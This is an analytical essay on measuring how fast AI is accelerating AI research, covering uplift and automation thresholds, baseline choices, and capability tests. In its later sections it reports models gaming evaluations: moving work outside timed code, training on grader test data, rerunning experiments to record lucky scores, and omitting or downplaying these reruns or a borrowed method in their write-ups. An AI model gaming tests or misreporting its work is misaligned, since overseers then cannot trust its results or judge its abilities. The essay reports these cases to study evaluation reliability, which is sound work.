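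The exponent on labour is high if researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. With more time, a team could design smaller experiments, catch bugs before they waste a day of computing, and learn more from each result. If these methods soon stop helping, finished code waits for chips and the exponent is low. Greenblatt thinks his formula works reasonably well for increases below about 30x, so it is least reliable in the range where Anthropic expected the doubling.

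Readers of Greenblatt's post raised a different objection to the 4x figure. They argued that if AI widens a company's tightest bottleneck fourfold, the company goes only as fast as its next-tightest bottleneck allows. Most employees could therefore feel four times as fast while the company sped up much less. Others replied that a company would move people and money to whatever was now holding it back. Greenblatt accepted the point about bottlenecks but doubted that it was the main reason for the gap between individual and overall speedups.

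Greenblatt and Anthropic agreed that AI had not doubled the pace of progress by April. Anthropic's 4x uplift, with an elasticity of 0.19, gives a progress multiplier of about 1.3x, and Greenblatt's 1.55x uplift gives about 1.2x under his own formula. But their figures imply very different amounts of warning before progress doubles. Uplift still had to grow tenfold on Anthropic's figures, but less than three and a half times on Greenblatt's.

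Anthropic also reasoned that any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so it would not show what Mythos Preview itself could do. Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce more.

### What happened by the autumn

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

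If that is right, progress roughly doubled while people were still essential. In its ratings for August, Anthropic classed none of its research work as done by Claude with little or no human involvement. METR had warned about roughly this situation in May, and Anthropic had considered it unlikely in April.

The evidence is not conclusive. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies. Progress on well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on messier work. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, the result surprised well-informed people. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a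 speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

The doubling can also be used to estimate how much faster the researchers must have become. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra reasons that algorithms must have improved about two to three times as fast as before, because better algorithms are only one source of progress. If labour and chips matter equally for finding better algorithms, the necessary uplift is the square of that, or roughly 4x to 9x.

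Cotra adds an effect that the simpler formulas leave out. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a team needs more and more labour just to keep up its new pace. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so the extra labour must come from AI. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be about 10x after several months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x.

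Taken at face value, 12x uplift and doubled progress give an elasticity of about 0.28 in the simplified formula. But the staff estimated their uplift relative to having no AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic's progress with a period when its researchers already used some AI. If their uplift in that earlier period was 1.5x, it has since risen eightfold, and the elasticity is about 0.33. Both values lie between Anthropic's implied 0.19 and the 0.5 at which 4x uplift doubles progress. Self-reports are too unreliable to determine the elasticity, but they do suggest that doubling progress took roughly three times the uplift that staff reported in April, not ten times.

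That calculation attributes the whole doubling to AI, but some of it may come from chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labour alone gives 2.15x algorithmic progress, while quadrupling both labour and chips gives 4x. After counting the extra chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company uses separate chips for experiments and for training its final models.

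Tadepalli's argument reduces the credit due to AI, but it also weakens Anthropic's case for waiting. The 40x estimate applies if researchers speed up but their computing power does not increase in response. If uplift makes each extra chip more valuable and the company therefore buys more chips, progress can double at a much lower uplift. AI's share of the credit could also be somewhat below half and still be substantial enough to meet Anthropic's acceleration condition. Tadepalli also concludes that the argument favours regulations that restrict computing power for research.

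Kaplan wrote in a December post that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. This suggests that Greenblatt's formula may overstate how much larger training runs contribute to progress. If larger runs account for a tenth of progress instead of a third, doubling progress takes about 3.9x labour instead of 5.3x. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Anthropic's view that researchers with good ideas still need chips to test them.

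Kaplan mainly studied a different measure of progress, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss does not reflect improvements from that later training. If AI mainly sped up research on reinforcement learning, progress on METR's benchmarks could double while the trend in loss barely changed. An elasticity estimated with one measure may therefore be wrong for a threshold that uses another.

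### Setting a threshold without knowing the elasticity

The evidence from the autumn supports guarding against dangerous uplift as well as autonomy. A developer can do this before it knows the elasticity of progress to uplift, by attaching lighter duties to an early threshold. Suppose it sets a warning line at 4x serial uplift. If Greenblatt's higher exponent is right, the pace of progress has already doubled by then. If Anthropic's April estimate is right, progress is only about 30% faster, and the warning has come much too early. A false alarm would do less harm if crossing the line committed the developer only to measuring its progress directly and bringing in outside reviewers. Stricter security and slower development could wait until the pace of progress had doubled, or until the developer expected it to.

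The automation threshold would still serve a separate purpose, because two companies could be improving their models at the same doubled pace, one with a thousand researchers choosing every direction and the other with none. Both would have half as much time as before to test each model, but only the first would have researchers who could notice a problem and refuse to continue.

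## Choosing the researcher to compare against

A developer that guards against both autonomy and uplift still has to choose a reference researcher, the person or team to compare the model with. This choice can matter as much as the model. The same AI system might easily replace a recent graduate who has an afternoon and no AI, but be nowhere near replacing ten experienced people who have a month and their own AI tools.

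### Entry-level, mid-career or world-class

A model crosses an automation threshold later when it is compared with a more senior researcher, because it must be able to do more. The same is true of an acceleration threshold like OpenAI's High level, which compares the model's effect with that of an imagined mid-career assistant. If the imagined assistant were world-class, the model would have to help researchers more to match it.

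Suppose a company has 100 researchers. Fifty juniors run experiments as instructed, forty mid-career people design them, and ten senior people choose what to work on. A model that can do all the juniors' work crosses an entry-level threshold. Even if the model works instantly, the company's output at most doubles.

The entry-level threshold therefore gives an early warning, but it may not test judgment much. A good junior researcher also notices when a result is too good to be true and asks someone about it. If the test consists of automatically scored tasks with clear instructions, a model can pass without doing this.

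Now suppose the model improves until it can also design the experiments. It can then do 90 of the 100 jobs, and output could rise as much as tenfold. But it would not meet a threshold that requires it to replace the senior people.

Comparing a model with a junior researcher is more informative when the model fails. According to METR, Anthropic based its low estimate of the risk from Opus 4.6 on the model's inability to easily automate entry-level researchers' jobs. Failing at a junior researcher's job is good evidence that a model cannot replace the whole staff, but the model could still speed up their work a lot.

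Labels such as "mid-career" and "world-class" are vague, but a developer can define them more precisely. Anthropic does this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which covers AI that can stand in for a world-leading specialist. In footnotes, Anthropic suggests that there might be hundreds of such specialists, that the team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The policy's AI R&D condition specifies the staff and the cost but not which AI tools the staff have.

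### One person or a team, average or best

A team combines skills that few individuals have, and its members check each other's work. A model will therefore reach an automation threshold later if the reference is a team rather than an individual.

Measuring a team instead of an individual usually also delays the crossing of an acceleration threshold, because people in a team wait for each other. Suppose four engineers each write five pieces of code a week, and a fifth can review 30. With AI, each of the four writes 15 pieces, an uplift of 3x. But the reviewer still gets through only 30 of the 60, so the team's finished work rises from 20 pieces to 30, an uplift of 1.5x. This would cross a 2x threshold for individuals but not one for the team.

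Using the best human attempt instead of the average also makes an automation threshold harder to reach, and more so as more people try the task. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above it. A developer can therefore delay reaching the threshold by paying a third person to attempt the task. Using the best attempt is reasonable because a company with several solutions will adopt the best one, but the model should then get several attempts as well.

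One weakness of comparing against the average researcher is that the average changes with the staff. If AI takes over junior work and the company stops hiring juniors, its average researcher becomes more senior and the automation threshold becomes harder to reach.

Using the best researchers as the reference instead of average ones could make an acceleration threshold arrive earlier or later, depending on whether the best gain more or less from AI than their colleagues do. If they gain less, the threshold arrives later. Using them may be the right choice in that case at a company where everyone else waits for their decisions.

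### Time and money

In METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from 2024, whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time limit. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents would therefore reach the automation threshold sooner if the comparison used a short time limit.

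METR (2026) has since suggested that this pattern arises because agents quickly find the improvements within their reach and then run out, while people go on to find harder ones. The pattern may be fading. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose and interpret experiments, found no clear sign that human experts would overtake the models if both had more computing time.

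For an acceleration threshold, a short measurement can exaggerate the gain. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with coding agents finished a first task faster and more accurately than people with chatbots, but lost most of that advantage when they had to extend the code without an agent. A short measurement can also understate the gain if people have not yet learned to use the tool.

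A model reaches an automation threshold later if it has to match people at equal cost. METR proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than an agent. For example, an agent with a horizon of $3,000 would be better value than a person for a $1,000 job, but not for a $10,000 job. In July 2026, METR estimated horizons of between $0 and $3,000 for the agents it tested on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

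The answer also depends on which costs the developer counts. In TasteVal, a human attempt cost $9,123 on average, about 32 times the $282 cost of an attempt by the best model. Both figures include only about $100 for computing time. If the experiments had cost $100,000, as they easily could at a large AI company, the totals would have been about $109,000 for the human and $100,000 for the model. Counting the cost of experiments makes it much easier for an expensive model to meet a cost condition, so it would reach an automation threshold sooner. It also makes the quality of the researcher's choices more important than the researcher's pay.

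Acceleration thresholds rarely include cost, and models would reach them later if they did. If AI doubles a researcher's output but costs as much as a second researcher, the company gets no more research for its money than it would by hiring. It might still prefer the AI, because good researchers are hard to find.

### The tools people already have

Models reach both kinds of threshold later when the reference researcher has better tools, because a researcher who already uses AI is harder to replace and gains less from the next model. Models therefore reach the thresholds first against a researcher with no AI, later against one with 2024 tools, and later still against one with last year's model.

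Comparing against a researcher who works without AI is the simplest option to describe, but it has become hard to do. The forum post *Cyborg evals* (2026) argues that most software engineers now depend so heavily on AI that they would be slower without it than engineers were before they had it. In the post's illustration, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 hours without AI. Suppose the same engineers need five hours with AI. They would be four times as fast as they would be without it today, but only 1.6 times as fast as in 2024.

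If a new baseline came from people who are out of practice, a model would therefore reach an acceleration threshold sooner. It would also reach an automation threshold sooner, because by completing the task it would appear to do 20 hours of human work instead of eight.

Volunteers' choices can bias the result the other way. In METR's (2026) study of open-source developers, 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, so leaving them out made the measured uplift too low.

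### A baseline that moves

*Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. Nobody has to give up AI, so such studies are fairly cheap and easy to repeat. But unlike a fixed baseline such as OpenAI's, they don't capture gains that build up over several models.

Suppose a company sets its acceleration threshold at 2x, and each of ten successive models makes its researchers 1.2 times as productive as the model before. The gains multiply, so with the tenth model the researchers are about 6.2 times (1.2^10) as productive as they were with their original tools. They pass 2x with the fourth model and 5x with the ninth, but the company measures 1.2x each time because it compares each model only with the one before.

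The same problem affects other AI risks. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than existing ones while total risk becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. For models that anyone can download, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls repeated comparison with a developer's own previous release a "slippery slope". A competitor's model is another moving baseline. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' frameworks allow weaker precautions if a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker ones.

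A company could multiply the successive gains to get a running total, but small errors would multiply too. If it overestimated each gain by 5%, measuring 1.26x instead of 1.2x, its total after ten models would be about 10x instead of 6.2x. It could also keep the original model available and occasionally ask some researchers to use it again. Comparing directly against the original would involve one measurement error instead of ten, although people used to a newer model might do badly with the old one.

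The moving comparison is still useful for deciding whether to give staff a new model, since it measures what that model adds. But a threshold for detecting a dangerous pace needs a fixed baseline, because the time left for testing depends on the total speedup.

A moving baseline can also keep an automation threshold out of reach. If the people in the comparison always have the newest model, that model must match them on its own to reach the threshold, which it can do only once they add nothing to its work.

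### The skill of the people using the model

Uplift varies between users even when the model and the baseline are fixed. Experts in the subject can have lower uplift because they are already fast. Suppose a task takes an expert two hours without AI and a newcomer six, and both finish in an hour and a half with it. The expert's uplift is about 1.3x and the newcomer's is 4x.

Several studies of software developers fit this pattern. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which AI increased completed tasks by about 26% and less experienced developers gained the most. In a separate trial, 16 experienced developers working on their own mature projects took 19% longer with AI. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) cites gains of 21–40% for junior developers and 7–16% for senior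 developers.

These figures may not apply to how AI researchers work now. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that earlier research examined tools that complete code or answer questions, and did not separate them from agents that carry out whole tasks. People who use agents spend more of their time giving instructions and checking results. Expertise may help more with that work, as it seemed to in Anthropic's coding sessions.

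The ability to catch errors can matter more than speed. Suppose AI cuts the time for a task to a fifth, but one output in five contains a serious error. Correcting an error immediately takes half as long as the original task, while missing it adds three times the original task's time later. A user who catches every error spends 0.2 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3 of the original time, an uplift of 3.3x. A user who catches only half spends 0.2 + (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 3) = 0.55, an uplift of 1.8x. But if the study ends before the missed errors come to light, the second user appears to have spent only 0.25 of the original time, an uplift of 4x, and wrongly ranks above the first.

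*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers with at least three years' professional experience. These developers planned the work, supervised the agents closely and gave them only a few tasks at a time. Working this way lowers uplift in the short run but may raise it over a whole project.

It is uncertain how much expertise protects people who delegate to agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, people with stronger coding backgrounds understood the resulting code better, even when they had used an agent. They also extended the code more accurately if they had used a chatbot, but not if they had used an agent. *(Im)Paired Programming* therefore suggests that experts and novices may struggle about equally without the agent.

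Using the tool well is a separate skill that takes practice, and TasteVal gives some evidence of this among AI researchers. Its human experts had to describe each experiment to an AI coder, and an automatic monitor rejected unsuitable descriptions. Three-quarters of the rejections were for leaving out necessary details. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing time and the last ten. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they still needed practice at instructing an AI system. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) similarly reports that experienced Claude users are much more successful than newcomers, though this may be partly because people who succeed with a tool are more likely to keep using it.

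If practice matters this much, a developer could cross an acceleration threshold without a new model, because its staff got better at using the one they had. Tests at release would miss this, so it would have to measure uplift again after some months, with the researchers whose work determines the developer's pace.

Nobody has a reliable way to convert one group's uplift into another's, so a developer cannot safely take a figure for junior programmers and adjust it for senior AI researchers. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five. Studies based on people's opinions also gave more favourable results than studies with objective measures.

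### Building a human baseline for AI research

For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts. According to *WeirdML time horizons*, the experts could use AI assistants, so even this early baseline does not measure how well people work without AI.

Few later benchmarks have human baselines as thorough. METR wrote in July 2026 that most good benchmarks for AI R&D had no human baseline, or had only a single score at eight or 40 hours. For its own NanoGPT work, METR interviewed two frequent contributors to the contest and estimated that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of labour, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. *WeirdML time horizons* used no human attempts and instead had language models estimate how long a median AI researcher would take without AI. Both methods are inexpensive, but an error in the estimate shifts every comparison that depends on it.

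TasteVal has one of the most careful recent baselines. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience directly related to their tasks. They first paid each expert to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. At least two experts then attempted each of the eight tasks, with up to 40 hours on a powerful chip and 120 hours overall. The median expert worked 67 hours, at an average rate of $119 an hour, and nobody reached the 120-hour limit. At $9,123 an attempt, the baseline cost about $219,000.

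The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but the same AI coder wrote the code for both the experts and the models. This isolates the skill that Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure. It also makes the reference researcher a person with a very good AI coder and no other AI help, which is an unusual way to work in 2026.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt on each task with the average of six attempts by each model. That makes the comparison harder for the models, but the strongest of them still did better. However, each task had three experts on average, and the best of those three may be well short of the best in the field.

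*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building and improving AI agents, gave people more AI help and much less time. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the model that also powered the competing agent. The agent scored below the stronger of the two people on most tasks, although neither side was consistently ahead. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because its score is the mean of three successful builds.

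Comparing a model against researchers who use AI is closer to the choice a company would face, since those are now the people the model would replace. If the comparison were with people working without AI, a model might cross an automation threshold years before a company would gain anything by replacing its staff. *AppSci-Bench* can detect what people still add, but only in the first four hours of work.

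## Testing what a model can do alone

Once a developer has chosen a reference researcher, it can test whether a model does that person's work without help. Most such tests follow the same procedure:

1. The developer chooses tasks that resemble parts of AI research and that a computer can score.
2. It works out how long a skilled person needs to reach a given score, by paying experts to try or by estimating.
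3. It runs the model on each task, usually several times.
4. It checks the transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) for cheating and technical faults.
5. It infers which abilities the model must lack.

If a model cannot do at all a task that everyone on a research staff could do in a day, it cannot replace that staff. Developers call this kind of test a rule-out evaluation, because a low score rules out a dangerous ability. A high score leaves the question open, since the model may still be unable to do the rest of the staff's work.

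A testing fault that lowers a model's scores can falsely reassure evaluators. While testing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could take into account at once. It retested Claude Opus 4.6 without the limit, and the new scores did not change its earlier conclusions.

### Anthropic's task suite

The suite that Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview includes five tasks with no practical upper limit on the score or with room left at the top:

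| Task | Score | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Equivalent human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level chip code (a "kernel") | Best speedup | 190x | 399x | 4x = 1 hour; 200x = 8 hours; 300x = 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series | Error (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speed up language-model training | Average speedup | 34x | 51.9x | Above 4x = 4 to 8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot | Highest score | 20.96 | 30.87 | Above 12 = 4 hours |
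| Write a compiler, which translates code for a machine | Complex tests passed | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

In the language-model task, the model tries to speed up code that trains a language model. Mythos Preview made the code run 51.9 times as fast on average, and Anthropic equates a 4x speedup with 4 to 8 hours of human work.

Speedup need not grow in proportion to hours of work, so the model's score of 51.9, about 13 times the person's 4, does not mean it did 13 times as much work. In the kernel task, one hour of human work corresponds to a speedup of 4x, eight hours to 200x and 40 hours to 300x. The seven hours after the first multiply the speedup by 50, but the next 32 multiply it by only 1.5. Anthropic lists no 40-hour mark for the language-model task, so we can tell from the score that Mythos Preview achieved more than a person would in 4 to 8 hours, but not how much more.

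The speedup depends on how slow the original code is. Engineers at an AI company have already removed the easy inefficiencies from the code they use every day, so Mythos Preview would not make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast.

Three of the five tasks have a 40-hour mark. Mythos Preview passed it on the kernel and forecast tasks but missed it on the compiler task. Anthropic writes that the model exceeds the top human thresholds on all the tasks, which does not fit the compiler score. Even a pass on all three would cover only a working week, and research projects often last months.

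### Why the suite stopped being useful

Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer shows that its models fall short of the abilities it worries about. The older Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed every 4-hour and 8-hour mark. Anthropic has also stopped reporting tasks scored from 0 to 1, because they no longer separate recent models. It considers this saturation the expected result for a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

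These suites are likely to saturate because developers need tasks that are short enough for experts to attempt and clear enough for a computer to score, which also makes it easy to train a model on similar tasks. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction.

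An invented example shows how saturation makes a test less informative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model could replace its staff, and that a model with this ability would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If only 10% of less capable models would pass, a failure lowers the developer's estimate from 10% to about 0.1%. But if 90% of less capable models would pass, a pass raises the estimate only to about 11%.

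More tests do not necessarily help. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability index, but most were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its position on the index uncertain.

### How the model gamed the scoring

Anthropic checked the transcripts and found two tricks that it had not seen in these tests before. The language-model task measures how long one part of the code takes to run. Mythos Preview moved all the relevant computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timed part only had to look up the result. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the runs that its checks flagged, and people reviewed every run that produced a top score.

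Mythos Preview did something similar in ordinary work. After speeding up some code for a user, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded an unusually fast measurement as a new best. Anyone who looked only at the best result would have wrongly thought the code had improved further.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable, so it is unlikely to lead a developer to wrongly rule out an ability. Correcting for cheating can lead to that mistake if the developer counts every run with cheating as a failure, because a model that could have done the task honestly will then appear unable to do it.

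### Time horizons

A time horizon combines the results of many tasks into one number. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To calculate it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long an expert takes on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can take this form:

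chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore cannot reliably do a day's work, and someone would still have to find out which of the eight-hour tasks it had failed.

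The horizon is more informative about autonomy than a single score because it shows how success changes as tasks get longer. But it depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which implies growth of about 17x a year instead of 10x.

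Estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain. A progress report by METR (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. An estimate of several days therefore depends on few tasks, and a few cases of cheating can change it greatly.

This happened in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Discarding the runs with cheating removed the data for several long tasks. The trade publication R&D World reports that the remaining data gave a horizon of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from under two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of its figures for the model robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI R&D. The interval is too wide to support such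 a firm conclusion.

METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people much longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models' abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Horizons on checkable tasks continue to grow exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. In one such task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

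### Tests on unpublished work

A model may recall a published solution instead of working it out. An outside partner of Anthropic avoided this by giving an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task that depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview found four of them, while Opus 4.6 had found two. Nobody had timed people on the full task, but from attempts at a simpler version, the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement the same four insights.

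Mythos Preview had too little time to run many experiments, so the result understates what it could do. But the testers said it missed the fifth insight partly because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. They warned that the task might be unusually easy to automate, because it had a clear scope, fairly fast feedback and little dependence on other code or earlier research.

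In a harder test by Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each model had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Post-training follows a model's initial training on text. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

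On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training, and part of its score came from breaking the task's rules. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, much as Mythos Preview did with its 160 experiments. Fable 5's transcript describes these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

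Newer models, which had probably learned about SDPO during training, came out before Owen and Bye had finished. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial copy of SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original paper's results. Fable 5 did not match them even when it had the paper's text, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

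### Two open research questions

The models in Epoch AI's test had a number to improve, but much research starts without one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors review the results. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables is receiving data unlike what it has seen before.

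Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credits for chips. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented chips and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffolding, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

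When those ideas seemed to fail, the agents rejected them after only small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data and moved to less ambitious ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

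These failures don't seem specific to one model. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, much of it on trying out ideas before running a substantial experiment. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, the agents did not hide or misrepresent experiments in their final papers, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because no automatic score rewarded a lucky run.

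Before the experiment, the research team surveyed twelve of its members. Nearly all expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but their median estimate of the chance of a favourable review was 30%. The agents did better at the engineering than these members expected, but worse at the research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not report that six days was too short to answer the question. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. They published most of the material so that others can check their judgment.

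They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI R&D. Those limits may also have reduced Fable 5's performance in Epoch AI's test, unless Owen and Bye had a version without them.

### Where models beat the experts

Models did much better in TasteVal, the test of choosing and interpreting experiments, whose human baseline cost about $219,000. Jaffe and Sherburn measure a model's skill by its compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours on a chip to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2x. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved 2.3x. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15x to 4.37x, because results vary greatly between the eight tasks.

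Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the final result, measured against the expert's score regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models have therefore become much quicker at reaching good solutions, which is valuable to a company short of chips even if the final solutions are no better.

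The human experts still judged results more carefully than Fable 5.1 did. The best of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

More recent tests on ordinary work have given results between these extremes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees.

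### Why the results differ

The tests differ in how clear the goal is, how the model learns whether it is succeeding, and which human achievement it has to match:

| Test | Goal and feedback | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test of Mythos Preview | Clear goal, fairly fast feedback | Estimated at several days to a week | 4 of 5 insights |
| Owen and Bye | Clear metric, but progress requires a new method | A finished research paper | 15% of the paper's gain for Sol, none for Fable 5 |
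| Kirgis and colleagues | Open question, feedback from AI reviewers | Papers by teams who had worked for months | Two rejections |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Clear metric, scoring usually in under 10 minutes | Best of at least two experts, with 40 hours of chip time each | 2.3x the expert's efficiency |

Clear goals help models a good deal. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the metric on four of their tasks. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14x to 0.057x. This is better evidence than a comparison between different tests, because the rest of the task stayed the same. But with only four tasks, the drops are not statistically significant. The experts had worked with the metric, and might also have done worse without it.

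Fast, reliable feedback can make up for poor judgment. A model that picks a bad idea in TasteVal sees a low score soon after the experiment ends and can try something else. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues learned from AI reviewers that their papers were weak, but a negative review does not show which of many possible changes would help. Checkable answers also make a model's exaggerations easier to catch.

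A clear metric was not enough in Epoch AI's test, however. The models started from a strong method, so tuning its settings could gain little, and matching SDPO required a new idea. TasteVal, where the models beat human experts, can be won without a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known components, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component.

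Owen and Bye found that models with access to SDPO still performed worse than SDPO itself, so prior knowledge of the method helps less than one might expect. But it does change what the test measures, because GPT-6 Astra's score is evidence about how well it can rebuild a published method, while Sol's is evidence about whether it can discover one. Any test based on a recent paper will stop being a useful test of discovery once developers train new models on that paper.

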